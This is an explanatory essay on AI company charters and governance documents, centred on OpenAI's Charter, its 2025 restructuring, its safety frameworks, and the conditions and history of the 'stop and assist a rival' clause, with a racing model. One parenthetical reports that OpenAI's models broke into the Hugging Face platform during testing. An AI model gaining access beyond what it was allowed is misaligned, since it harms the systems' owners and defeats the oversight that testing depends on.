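# Charters of AI companies as governance commitments: what they promise, how they are revised, and how outsiders use them

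## What is an AI company's charter, and how does it differ from its other governing documents?

An AI company's charter is a public statement of the principles that the company says it will follow while it develops its technology. The best known is the OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2018. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines in the Charter as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. Much of the Charter consists of general values that any company might list, but it also contains promises of restraint, including one that is very unusual for a business. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and to start helping it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first.

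People outside the company have since cited such promises to state officials, in court and at street protests, often hoping to slow AI development. How much they can achieve depends heavily on which document contains the promise. AI developers publish several kinds of governing document. Different people control each kind, and the names can be confusing. American lawyers routinely use "charter" for the certificate of incorporation, the legal filing that creates a corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI uses the word in both senses. Paragraph 4 concerns the "OpenAI Charter" on the company's website, which campaigners quote, while paragraph 19 concerns "the PBC Delaware charter", meaning the filing.

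### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, filing its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and published its Charter in April 2018. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit to raise money from investors, and Microsoft put in an initial $1 billion, as the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim recounts in The Conversation. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general by letter that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the company. OpenAI and California's attorney general signed a memorandum on 27 October 2025, and OpenAI announced its new structure the next day. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is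 OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and attorneys general

The directors of any American corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone or something other than themselves. The corporation's legal form determines whom or what the directors must serve and who can sue to enforce those duties.

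The directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the shareholders, who elect them and can sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its income as profit to any private person. Its directors owe their duties to the purpose stated in its charter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that usually only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

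A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Courts rarely second-guess how directors strike that balance. Shareholders can sue over it, but the people the company is meant to benefit cannot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the form as giving its board "legal latitude" to weigh more than profit. A PBC's directors may put the public purpose ahead of profit in a given decision, but the form does not by itself oblige them to.

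OpenAI's nonprofit is subject to oversight by state attorneys general. These are the states' chief legal officers, and they supervise charities, whose beneficiaries are often too many or too vaguely defined to look after their own interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general's office as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California law also covers charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. Because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, it answers to both states' attorneys general.

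The 2025 restructuring left OpenAI with a mixture of these forms. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission. By default, the company's directors would only have had to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and several nonprofit lawyers, objected to this in May 2025. The attorneys general won a partial exception, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues but lets them balance it against shareholders' interests on everything else, including lobbying.

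The Foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints every director through a special class of shares, whatever the size of its financial stake. Ebrahim therefore overstates the nonprofit's loss in reading the 26% stake as giving up nearly three-quarters of its control. The Foundation's control is still incomplete, however. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points to a clause in the company's certificate that also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

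The more serious worry is that the two boards overlap. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (all except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano) also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

### Five kinds of document

A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation and sets its purpose. The copy attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California gives the original purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI, for the public benefit, and irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes. This version does not mention AGI. OpenAI later adopted the wording "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes.

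Changing such a clause takes a formal vote, but that vote may not involve outsiders. Under the bylaws that OpenAI registered in 2017, the members vote on amendments and the directors are the only members, so the board votes on changes to the nonprofit's purpose. The new company's certificate is harder to alter. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend the article that states its mission. Under the memorandum, the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents, but the attorney general has no express veto.

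Anthropic has also changed the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. In 2021 the company's stated benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Every later version that the software developer Willison (2026) saw, up to 2024, refers instead to the long-term benefit of humanity.

The Charter, by contrast, is a web page. OpenAI wrote no amendment procedure into it and made nobody responsible for enforcing it. The attorneys general brought it into the 2025 restructuring, which requires the company to publish it as the description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. But the memorandum does not list edits to the Charter among the changes that need the Foundation's approval or those that require notice to California. Not For Private Gain, which welcomed the Charter's inclusion, concedes that the promise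 to assist a rival would have to be in the company's certificate to be legally binding, and it is not there.

Most American nonprofits also describe their mission in Form 990, a tax return they file every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024 and was signed by Altman as chief executive, gives the mission in one sentence that matches the Charter. Filers can change the wording each year, and OpenAI has done so several times. Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the wording still carries some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. Anthropic is not a nonprofit, so it does not file Form 990.

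Safety frameworks are more technical documents that set out which tests and safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and sets two thresholds in each, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified them, its stated policy is to "halt further development".

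An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Under the 2025 memorandum, that committee can stop a release even if the framework would allow it. OpenAI still described this arrangement in November 2026, though a little loosely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

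OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and in August 2026 it announced that it was doing so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were by then approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. (Hugging Face is an AI platform that OpenAI's models had broken into during testing that summer.) The company also promised stronger monitoring and higher safeguards, so the new framework may well be stricter. But OpenAI itself decided to reopen the existing rules just as they were beginning to constrain it.

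State law covers only part of this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and with European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for violating the new framework. The promise to halt development appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

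Finally, some developers publish a description of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, covers whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, what it should refuse, and how it should behave when nobody has given a preference. Some of its rules can't be overridden by users or outside developers, including the one against helping someone make a bomb. Others are defaults that a user can change. For example, the model should avoid abuse by default, but it should generally write a comic insult when a user asks for one.

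OpenAI's Model Spec mostly covers how its models should behave, and only occasionally how the company should. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The Spec does contain a few corporate promises, such as never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, so a model that falls short of it does not by itself prove that the company broke a promise.

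| Document | Example | Who can change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI, with no set procedure | Uncertain; the attorneys general have the best claim, through the 2025 agreements |
| Certificate of incorporation | OpenAI, Inc., 2015 (nonprofit) | The nonprofit's directors, by vote | The directors and the state attorney general |
| Certificate of incorporation | OpenAI Group PBC, 2025 (company) | The company, with the Foundation's approval for changes to the mission | Shareholders; the attorneys general, for terms they secured in 2025 |
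| Mission statement in tax filings | OpenAI's Form 990 for 2024 | The nonprofit, every year | The IRS, through the tax exemption |
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | OpenAI | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; California, for the separate SB 53 framework |
| Document on model behaviour | Model Spec, since 2024 | OpenAI staff from several departments | OpenAI; outsiders can test models against it and complain |

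### Aims, promises and promises with a trigger

The wording of a sentence matters as much as where it appears, because charters mix statements of very different strength and a hurried reader can easily mistake one for another.

Some statements in OpenAI's Charter are only aims. OpenAI writes that "we seek to create a global community" to work on AGI's challenges, and it would keep its word by trying, even if no such community formed. Other statements are unconditional promises. OpenAI commits "to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and in the same sentence commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The second commitment applied from the day of publication, to ordinary AI as well as AGI. However, OpenAI and its critics can disagree indefinitely about what counts as "unduly".

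The verb in a sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence is a promise or an aim. OpenAI says it is "committed to providing public goods", which sounds firm, and gives publishing most of its research as the current example, but then adds that it expects to publish less in future. An aim also doesn't always bind less than a promise. The purpose clause in a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is worded as an aim, yet directors have a legal duty to follow it and an attorney general can sue if they neglect it. An outsider may well be able to do more with such a clause than with a flat promise on a website.

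A conditional promise does not require a company to act until the condition is met. One example is the Preparedness Framework's halt at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI has at least described the capabilities that would trigger it. Another is the best-known sentence in the Charter, in which OpenAI writes that "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project", referring to a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. A company can leave such a promise on its website for years without having to give anything up. Once the condition looks near, the argument shifts from whether the company will keep its promise to whether the condition has been met, and OpenAI did not name anyone in the Charter to decide that.

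## What does OpenAI's Charter promise?

The Charter is fewer than 500 words long. It opens with OpenAI's mission and then sets out principles under four headings. In the opening, OpenAI writes that it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in doing so. Much of the disagreement about the Charter is about that sentence, because a company that meant it literally would sometimes have good reason to help a competitor.

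### The four headings

In the "Broadly distributed benefits" section of its Charter, OpenAI makes commitments on harm and concentrated power and says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The nonprofit directors' legal duty, however, comes from the certificate of incorporation, not from the Charter. OpenAI also expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" that could compromise broad benefit, though a company can minimise such conflicts and still have large ones. OpenAI set no limit in the Charter on what investors or staff could earn, and did not explain whether "the benefit of all" would mean, for example, cheap access to AGI or a share of the profits.

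Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to doing "the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other developers to adopt it. It does not promise to finish that research before building AGI, or to hold a system back if the research fails. In the stop-and-assist clause, which some sources call "merge and assist", OpenAI promises to help any rival "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI says it made this promise because it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

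This commitment is firm but narrow. It applies only if the rival is both careful and ahead. If a reckless company takes the lead, OpenAI has promised nothing, and might even feel obliged to race harder. When the commitment does apply, OpenAI would stop competing with that one project but could keep developing AI and competing with everyone else. OpenAI also made no promise to slow down if it was in the lead itself, as it presumably hoped to be. The details depend on "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to want the help. The Charter says only that a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether any rival has met that condition.

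The Charter uses "must" only once, under "Technical leadership", where OpenAI writes that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Strictly speaking, this is an argument rather than a promise: OpenAI believes that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI's effects on society. For AI short of AGI, it says only that it will "strive to lead", and only in areas that fit its mission and expertise. OpenAI doesn't specify here when it could stop trying to stay at the cutting edge.

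"Cooperative orientation" is the loosest of the four principles. OpenAI "will actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions, but it doesn't name them or say what they would work on. It expects to publish less and expects sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, but it doesn't commit to sharing any particular amount. The Charter's most concrete offer of cooperation, the promise to help a rival, appears under safety.

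### Giving way and staying ahead

OpenAI promises to give way to a rival and insists, a few lines later, that it must be among the leaders. The two statements are consistent if the mission is a good outcome for humanity, whoever builds AGI, and technical leadership is only a means to it. A laboratory that is far behind has little to offer the front-runner, and its decision to stop competing would have little effect. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expressed this view in a line that Not For Private Gain now quotes against the company: "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity." He had written something similar in an early email, hoping to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". On this reading, OpenAI works at the frontier until a careful rival gets closer to AGI, and then offers that rival its people and knowledge.

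Sceptics can point to the reasons for founding OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages released by OpenAI and through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, includes one that Sam Altman sent to Musk in May 2015, before they helped to found it. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor is "value-aligned", and people who started the company because they cared who built AI may find it hard to conclude, years later, that a competitor is.

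The promise to give way may also be hard to keep in practice. The need to lead shapes what OpenAI does every day, but the promise takes effect only when somebody else is close to AGI. By then the company will have spent years raising money and hiring people in order to win. Brockman acknowledged some of this in 2019, when he called the pull between competing hard and staying open to someone else's success the core tension in designing OpenAI's strategy. He thought that going all the way in either direction would be a mistake.

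Brockman's reading fits the wording better, because the opening sentence about aiding others would otherwise have no purpose. The sceptical reading is a prediction about how a company will behave under pressure, which careful drafting can't disprove.

### How OpenAI wrote and used the Charter

OpenAI's founders considered more formal safeguards before they had a Charter. In June 2015, Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", with five people deciding unclear cases. That November, in an email that OpenAI later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. That plan was narrower than the Charter, but it gave the decision to the board, whereas the Charter's stop-and-assist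 clause doesn't specify who decides.

The Charter grew out of OpenAI's need for money. By Brockman's account, the company realised in about 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars, more than it could raise as a nonprofit. It then spent about a year compiling the Charter so that everyone agreed on what OpenAI stood for before it chose a new legal structure. The timing of emails to Musk fits this account. On 25 March 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times the money they put in. Eight days later Altman sent a draft of the Charter to Musk, who had left the board in February and replied within the hour, "Sounds fine". The Charter's sentence about "substantial resources" therefore described a plan that was already under way.

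In that draft, OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative work". It dropped the word "creative" before publication. The change matters because the stop-and-assist clause applies only when a rival is close to AGI, and much economically valuable work is not creative.

The clause seems to have come from the people most worried about safety. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that Dario Amodei's notes show him advocating it. Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, one of the rivals the clause might oblige OpenAI to help.

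OpenAI soon gave the Charter a role in its contracts. According to a draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk in March 2019, the new for-profit company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. Brockman said that year that, in daily work, the Charter depended mostly on hiring people who believed in it and would make some personal sacrifices to follow it. Staff who thought the company was going wrong could raise this directly with its leaders, and often did.

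Outsiders were less impressed by the Charter. *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (The Next Web, 2020) said it had taken on "a quasi-religious quality". The article drew on reporting by Karen Hao, a journalist who spent three days at OpenAI's office and found a gap between its public principles and its private conduct.

Some former employees came to agree with her. *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, published by The Decoder, describes a brief that twelve of them tried to file in Musk's lawsuit in 2025. They wrote that the mission in the Charter was central to their decisions to join, and that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people who cared about safety. Some had reportedly turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called the Charter "a smokescreen" that attracted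 idealistic talent without providing any real check on the company. The judge refused the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. No court tested Markov's accusation at that stage, but he and Brockman agree that the Charter helped OpenAI hire.

OpenAI's leaders and staff also cited the stop-and-assist clause to show that they understood the danger of racing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, quoted it for this purpose in a 2022 post on common misconceptions about OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman listed the clause, the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control as parts of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. These citations are decent evidence that OpenAI saw the problem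 but much weaker evidence of what it would do, since a company can understand why a race is dangerous and still take part.

The company's paraphrases of the clause also changed over time. In the 2019 draft announcement, OpenAI said it was "willing to merge" with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing. The Charter does not mention that possible loss to investors, but "willing" is weaker than the Charter's "commit". In 2023 Altman described the clause as being about helping other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them". By April 2026 the company was writing more loosely of periods when it would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts", as The Indian Express reported in *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*.

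### Why promise to help a rival?

A business needs a good reason to promise to help its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave one more than four years before the Charter, using a simple mathematical model of a race to build AI.

Each of several teams has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

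Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

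Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. The runner-up is 0.1 behind, so it can win only by being more than 0.1 less safe than the leader. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.5, an outcome it would value at almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 to the runner-up (0.6 times 0.5), so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking because it gets 0.1 either way. The leader then wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

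If the runner-up withdraws, the leader's nearest competitor is 0.5 behind, and the leader can choose complete safety. The benefit is smaller if another team is close behind. With the third team at 0.7 instead of 0.4, the withdrawal would double the lead to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 60%. If the third team withdraws and the runner-up stays, the leader's safety does not change.

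The same assumptions also give averages over every possible draw of capabilities. The table uses a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5. The figures for two and three teams come directly from Armstrong and colleagues' formula, and the others follow from their set-up.

| Who races | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Three teams | 53% |
| Three teams, but the third-placed one withdraws | 53% |
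| Three teams, but the runner-up withdraws | 19% |
| Three teams, one of which withdraws whenever it is not in the lead | 42% |
| Only two teams ever enter | 42% |

These numbers lend some support to OpenAI's insistence on technical leadership, because a promise to stop competing helps a lot when it comes from a close second but not at all when it comes from a team further back. But they also show a problem with joining the race in order to make the promise. If a team enters and then faithfully withdraws whenever it is behind, the average risk is the same as if it had stayed out, because keeping the promise only cancels the danger the team added by entering.

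OpenAI could fairly reply that it also promised to assist the leader, which the table leaves out. In the example with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, suppose the third-placed team's help raised the leader from 0.9 to 1.0. The leader's margin over the second team would double from 0.1 to 0.2, and its safety would double from 0.2 to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest joint projects as a way to reduce enmity, and they think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors.

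Their most surprising result is that information can make a race more dangerous. With three teams and the same settings as in the table, the chance of disaster is 33% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 53% if every team knows them all. This is a problem for the stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI can't act on it without some idea of how close its rivals are to AGI. Competitors with the same knowledge could tell how much safety they needed to give up to get ahead.

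The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. In the 2023 post, Altman called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If he is right, working at the frontier is less dangerous than the model implies. However, he also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, so he evidently thought that one could advance faster than the other. He also expected that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

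The runner-up's withdrawal makes the leader more careful only if the leader expects it. A leader that doubts the promise will keep cutting its precautions in case the runner-up tries to overtake. This is why the twelve former employees cared so much about who controlled OpenAI. They argued that under the restructuring it had proposed in 2024, the company could "no longer credibly commit" to the clause, because shareholders would want it to catch up instead. Brockman had described another limit in 2019, saying that the commitment could not be unilateral and that other serious developers needed to make similar ones. The model supports his point, because when the runner-up drops out, the third-placed team takes its place and the leader has to worry about that team instead.

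## When must OpenAI stop competing and assist a rival?

OpenAI's Charter requires the company to stop competing when a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". Every part of that condition must hold at once. OpenAI defined AGI but not the other terms, so anyone judging whether the commitment applies must first decide what those terms mean.

### Which rivals count

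A "project" could be a company, a government programme, a university laboratory or one division of a larger firm. If Google's AI lab qualified, OpenAI would have to help part of a conglomerate that competes with it in several other businesses.

The term "value-aligned" leaves open whose values OpenAI had in mind. The most natural standard is the Charter itself, under which a rival would qualify if it also aims at broad benefit and tries not to concentrate power. A stricter standard that required agreement with OpenAI about how to build and sell AI would exclude nearly everybody. Anthropic is the obvious test case because its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, is close to OpenAI's, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela held senior jobs at OpenAI before they left in 2020. But two developers with nearly the same mission can still each believe that the other should not win.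 *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) describes a deep schism between the two companies and blames it for a race towards ever more powerful models.

"Safety-conscious" could mean only that a developer worries about safety and spends money on it, or it could mean that the developer is likely to build AGI without a disaster, which is far harder to show. On a middle reading, the rival must be at least as careful as OpenAI. OpenAI could then refuse to help only by claiming to be more careful than the rival, and most competitors would probably claim the same about themselves.

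### How close is "close"?

The Charter defines AGI fairly concretely, but OpenAI's leaders have not stuck to that definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article, compares it with two other tests. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Then, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." At the same briefing he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Only the Charter's definition governs the clause, but these leaders would have to apply it.

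OpenAI gives only an example of what would count as "comes close". A typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance within two years, so OpenAI could insist on a 90% chance within six months without contradicting the text. It doesn't say whose estimate would count.

The same sentence mentions "case-by-case agreements". This could mean that OpenAI would negotiate with each promising rival in advance and write the condition into a contract, so a rival without a contract would have nothing to invoke. Or the duty could apply even without a contract, with the agreements settling only the details of the help. The second reading fits the words "we commit" better.

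"Success" is also ambiguous. It might mean building AGI at all, building it first, or building it safely, since the outcome OpenAI describes in the Charter's opening is "safe and beneficial AGI". A rival could have an 80% chance of building AGI but a 20% chance of building it safely.

Finally, "before we do" can attach to either "comes close" or "building AGI". If it goes with "comes close", OpenAI has no obligation as long as it got near AGI before the rival did. If it goes with "building AGI", OpenAI would have to stop competing and assist a rival that was likely to finish first, even if OpenAI was also close. The second reading fits the clause's purpose better, because OpenAI was worried about a late race, when several developers would be close at once.

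### Three rivals with a 30% chance each

Suppose three careful rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so AGI within two years is more likely than not, even before counting OpenAI's own efforts. But no single rival's chance exceeds 50%, so under the example condition OpenAI would not have to assist any of them. Even with only two such rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

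In reality, the rivals will tend to succeed or fail together, because they train similar systems on similar chips and copy ideas that work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can reach AGI. If they can, each rival has a 60% chance of getting there within two years; otherwise none will. Each rival's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to half of 1 − 0.4³, or about 47%.

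| How the three rivals' prospects are linked | Each rival's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 66% |
| All depend on whether current methods work (even odds) | 30% | 47% |
| All succeed or all fail | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone has learned that current methods work | 60% | 94% |

Linked progress makes the combined chance smaller, but it also makes the trigger likely to apply to several rivals at once. In the table's last row, all three rivals pass 50% together, and OpenAI, which uses much the same methods, probably passes it too. The Charter commits OpenAI to assisting "this project", in the singular, and has no rule for choosing among three.

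Reading "success" as finishing first would solve that problem, because only one project at a time can have a better-than-even chance of being first. But the trigger would then hardly ever operate in a close race, which is the dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If OpenAI and three rivals were level, each would have a 25% chance of finishing first, even if AGI was certain to arrive within the two years.

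### Who would decide?

OpenAI named nobody in the Charter to decide when it must stop competing and assist a rival. The company's directors must set shareholders' interests aside only on safety and security issues, so whether they must do so here depends on whether giving way to a rival is a safety decision. OpenAI placed the clause under "Long-term safety", which is a strong argument that it is.

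The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is one candidate for the job. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from November 2025, host Rob Wiblin suggests that if the committee can define "safety and security" for itself, there is almost no limit to the constraints it could put on releases. But blocking releases would not give a rival anything, and OpenAI would still have to negotiate and sign an agreement to help. At the time, the committee had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, and the episode's guest, lawyer Tyler Whitmer, worried about how well they would withstand commercial pressure. Such a group would find it hard to estimate a competitor's odds of building AGI.

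The Foundation's full board could also take up the question. Paul Christiano, one of two Foundation directors who do not also sit on the company's board, has a background in AI safety and joined on 9 September 2026, as *OpenAI Report Card* records. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. He therefore has reason to ask whether the clause applies, but he would need to persuade colleagues, most of whom also answer for the company's commercial performance.

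### What would assistance involve?

OpenAI could assist a rival by sharing its safety research, which it more or less promises to do elsewhere in the Charter. It could also lend staff or computing power, license its models and techniques, or merge with the rival. Any of these might satisfy the text, and some would require OpenAI to give up almost nothing. Tech Brew describes the clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival, which is much more specific than the Charter's word "assisting".

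"Stop competing" is just as vague. OpenAI might stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones it has, or it might leave the market. It would struggle to stop competing with only one rival, because a model it builds to compete with Google's also competes with Anthropic's. According to 80,000 Hours, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now run to 2032 and allow it to commercialise AGI independently. So even if OpenAI stopped competing, Microsoft, a much larger company, could continue with the technology OpenAI had already built.

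OpenAI could also argue that its promise elsewhere in the Charter not to "unduly concentrate power" forbids the most generous kinds of help, since a merger of two leading developers might do that. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition law may also be an obstacle. Four consumers have already sued OpenAI and three other developers over an alleged agreement to slow down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

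### Microsoft's reported veto in 2019

The clause first nearly mattered about a year after OpenAI published it, when the company was negotiating Microsoft's investment, according to an investigation in *The New Yorker*. The investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) credits it to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

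According to Tech Brew's summary, preserving the clause was Amodei's top safety demand in the negotiations, but as the deal closed he discovered that Microsoft could veto any merger under it. If that is right, OpenAI had let an investor block the most far-reaching form of assistance while still advertising the promise without qualification. Such a veto would also seem inconsistent with the agreements in which investors accepted that the Charter's aims came first.

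The evidence is the notes of one participant, Amodei, who now runs a company that would benefit if OpenAI kept the promise. But he had little reason to invent a contract term in private notes while he still worked at OpenAI. A veto over mergers would also have left OpenAI free to stop competing, or to help a rival in other ways.

### The Anthropic merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI came closer to an actual merger in November 2023, when its directors discussed combining with Anthropic in the few days between Altman's firing and his return. Two of the directors have since described the discussions under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

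Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist and a director at the time of the talks, said in a deposition that Anthropic had expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). The deal could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call between the board and Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. He remembered the other directors being much more supportive than he was, and said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know what the obstacles were, but Marketing AI Institute infers that the likely problem was the two companies' agreements with investors.

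It is also unclear who approached whom. Sutskever did not know whether Helen Toner, another director, had contacted Anthropic or the reverse, though he thought she was the most supportive of the proposal. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner quickly disputed the account on social media. In testimony in May 2026, she confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive. "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," she said, according to Lopatto's live coverage (2026).

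The merger talks with Anthropic are weak evidence that OpenAI would keep its promise if the trigger were met. A merger would have resembled what the clause describes, since OpenAI would have joined a rival known for its concern about safety. But the board was looking for a way out of a leadership crisis, and Sutskever's account of the talks was not about how close Anthropic was to AGI. The talks do show that most of the directors at the time were willing to consider a merger.

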